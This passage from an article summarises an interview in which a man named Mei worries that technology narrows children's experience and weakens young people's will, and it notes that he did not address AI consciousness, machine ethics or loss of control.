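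His earlier remarks in the conversation help explain his worry about narrowing. He thought that children in Beijing and Guangzhou now live in much the same world, playing the same games and listening to the same songs. He contrasted this with his first trip to Guangzhou twenty years before, when he and his companions walked for an hour without finding anywhere they were willing to eat, until a taxi driver took them to a Hunanese restaurant. He doubted that technology has given children more of the world. He distinguished things that happen to a person from experiences that become part of them, and suggested that people gain more such experiences by forming close ties with their neighbours.

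He also said that without the internet and AI, we would know much less about the world and imagine much more. He thought young people today have so much information that they plan everything in advance, and that too many options and the wish to control the future make them less able to act. He was describing people he has met, and didn't try to separate the effect of AI from that of the internet or a tougher job market.

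He admitted that he watches short videos too and finds it hard to stop, and he recommended rules such as keeping the phone out of the bedroom. He also said that going out for a meal is sometimes better than staying at home.

None of this amounts to a position on the questions philosophers of mind usually ask about AI. Mei did not say in the interview whether an AI system could be conscious or have aims of its own as an agent. Nor did he discuss machine ethics, the study of what moral rules a machine should follow and who should choose them. He described dangers that people face from their own use of technology, such as a narrower life or a weaker will. The only sign of his interest in the larger danger, that people might lose control of AI altogether, is the word "singularity" in the subtitle of the 2019 paper, which doesn't show whether he was worried.
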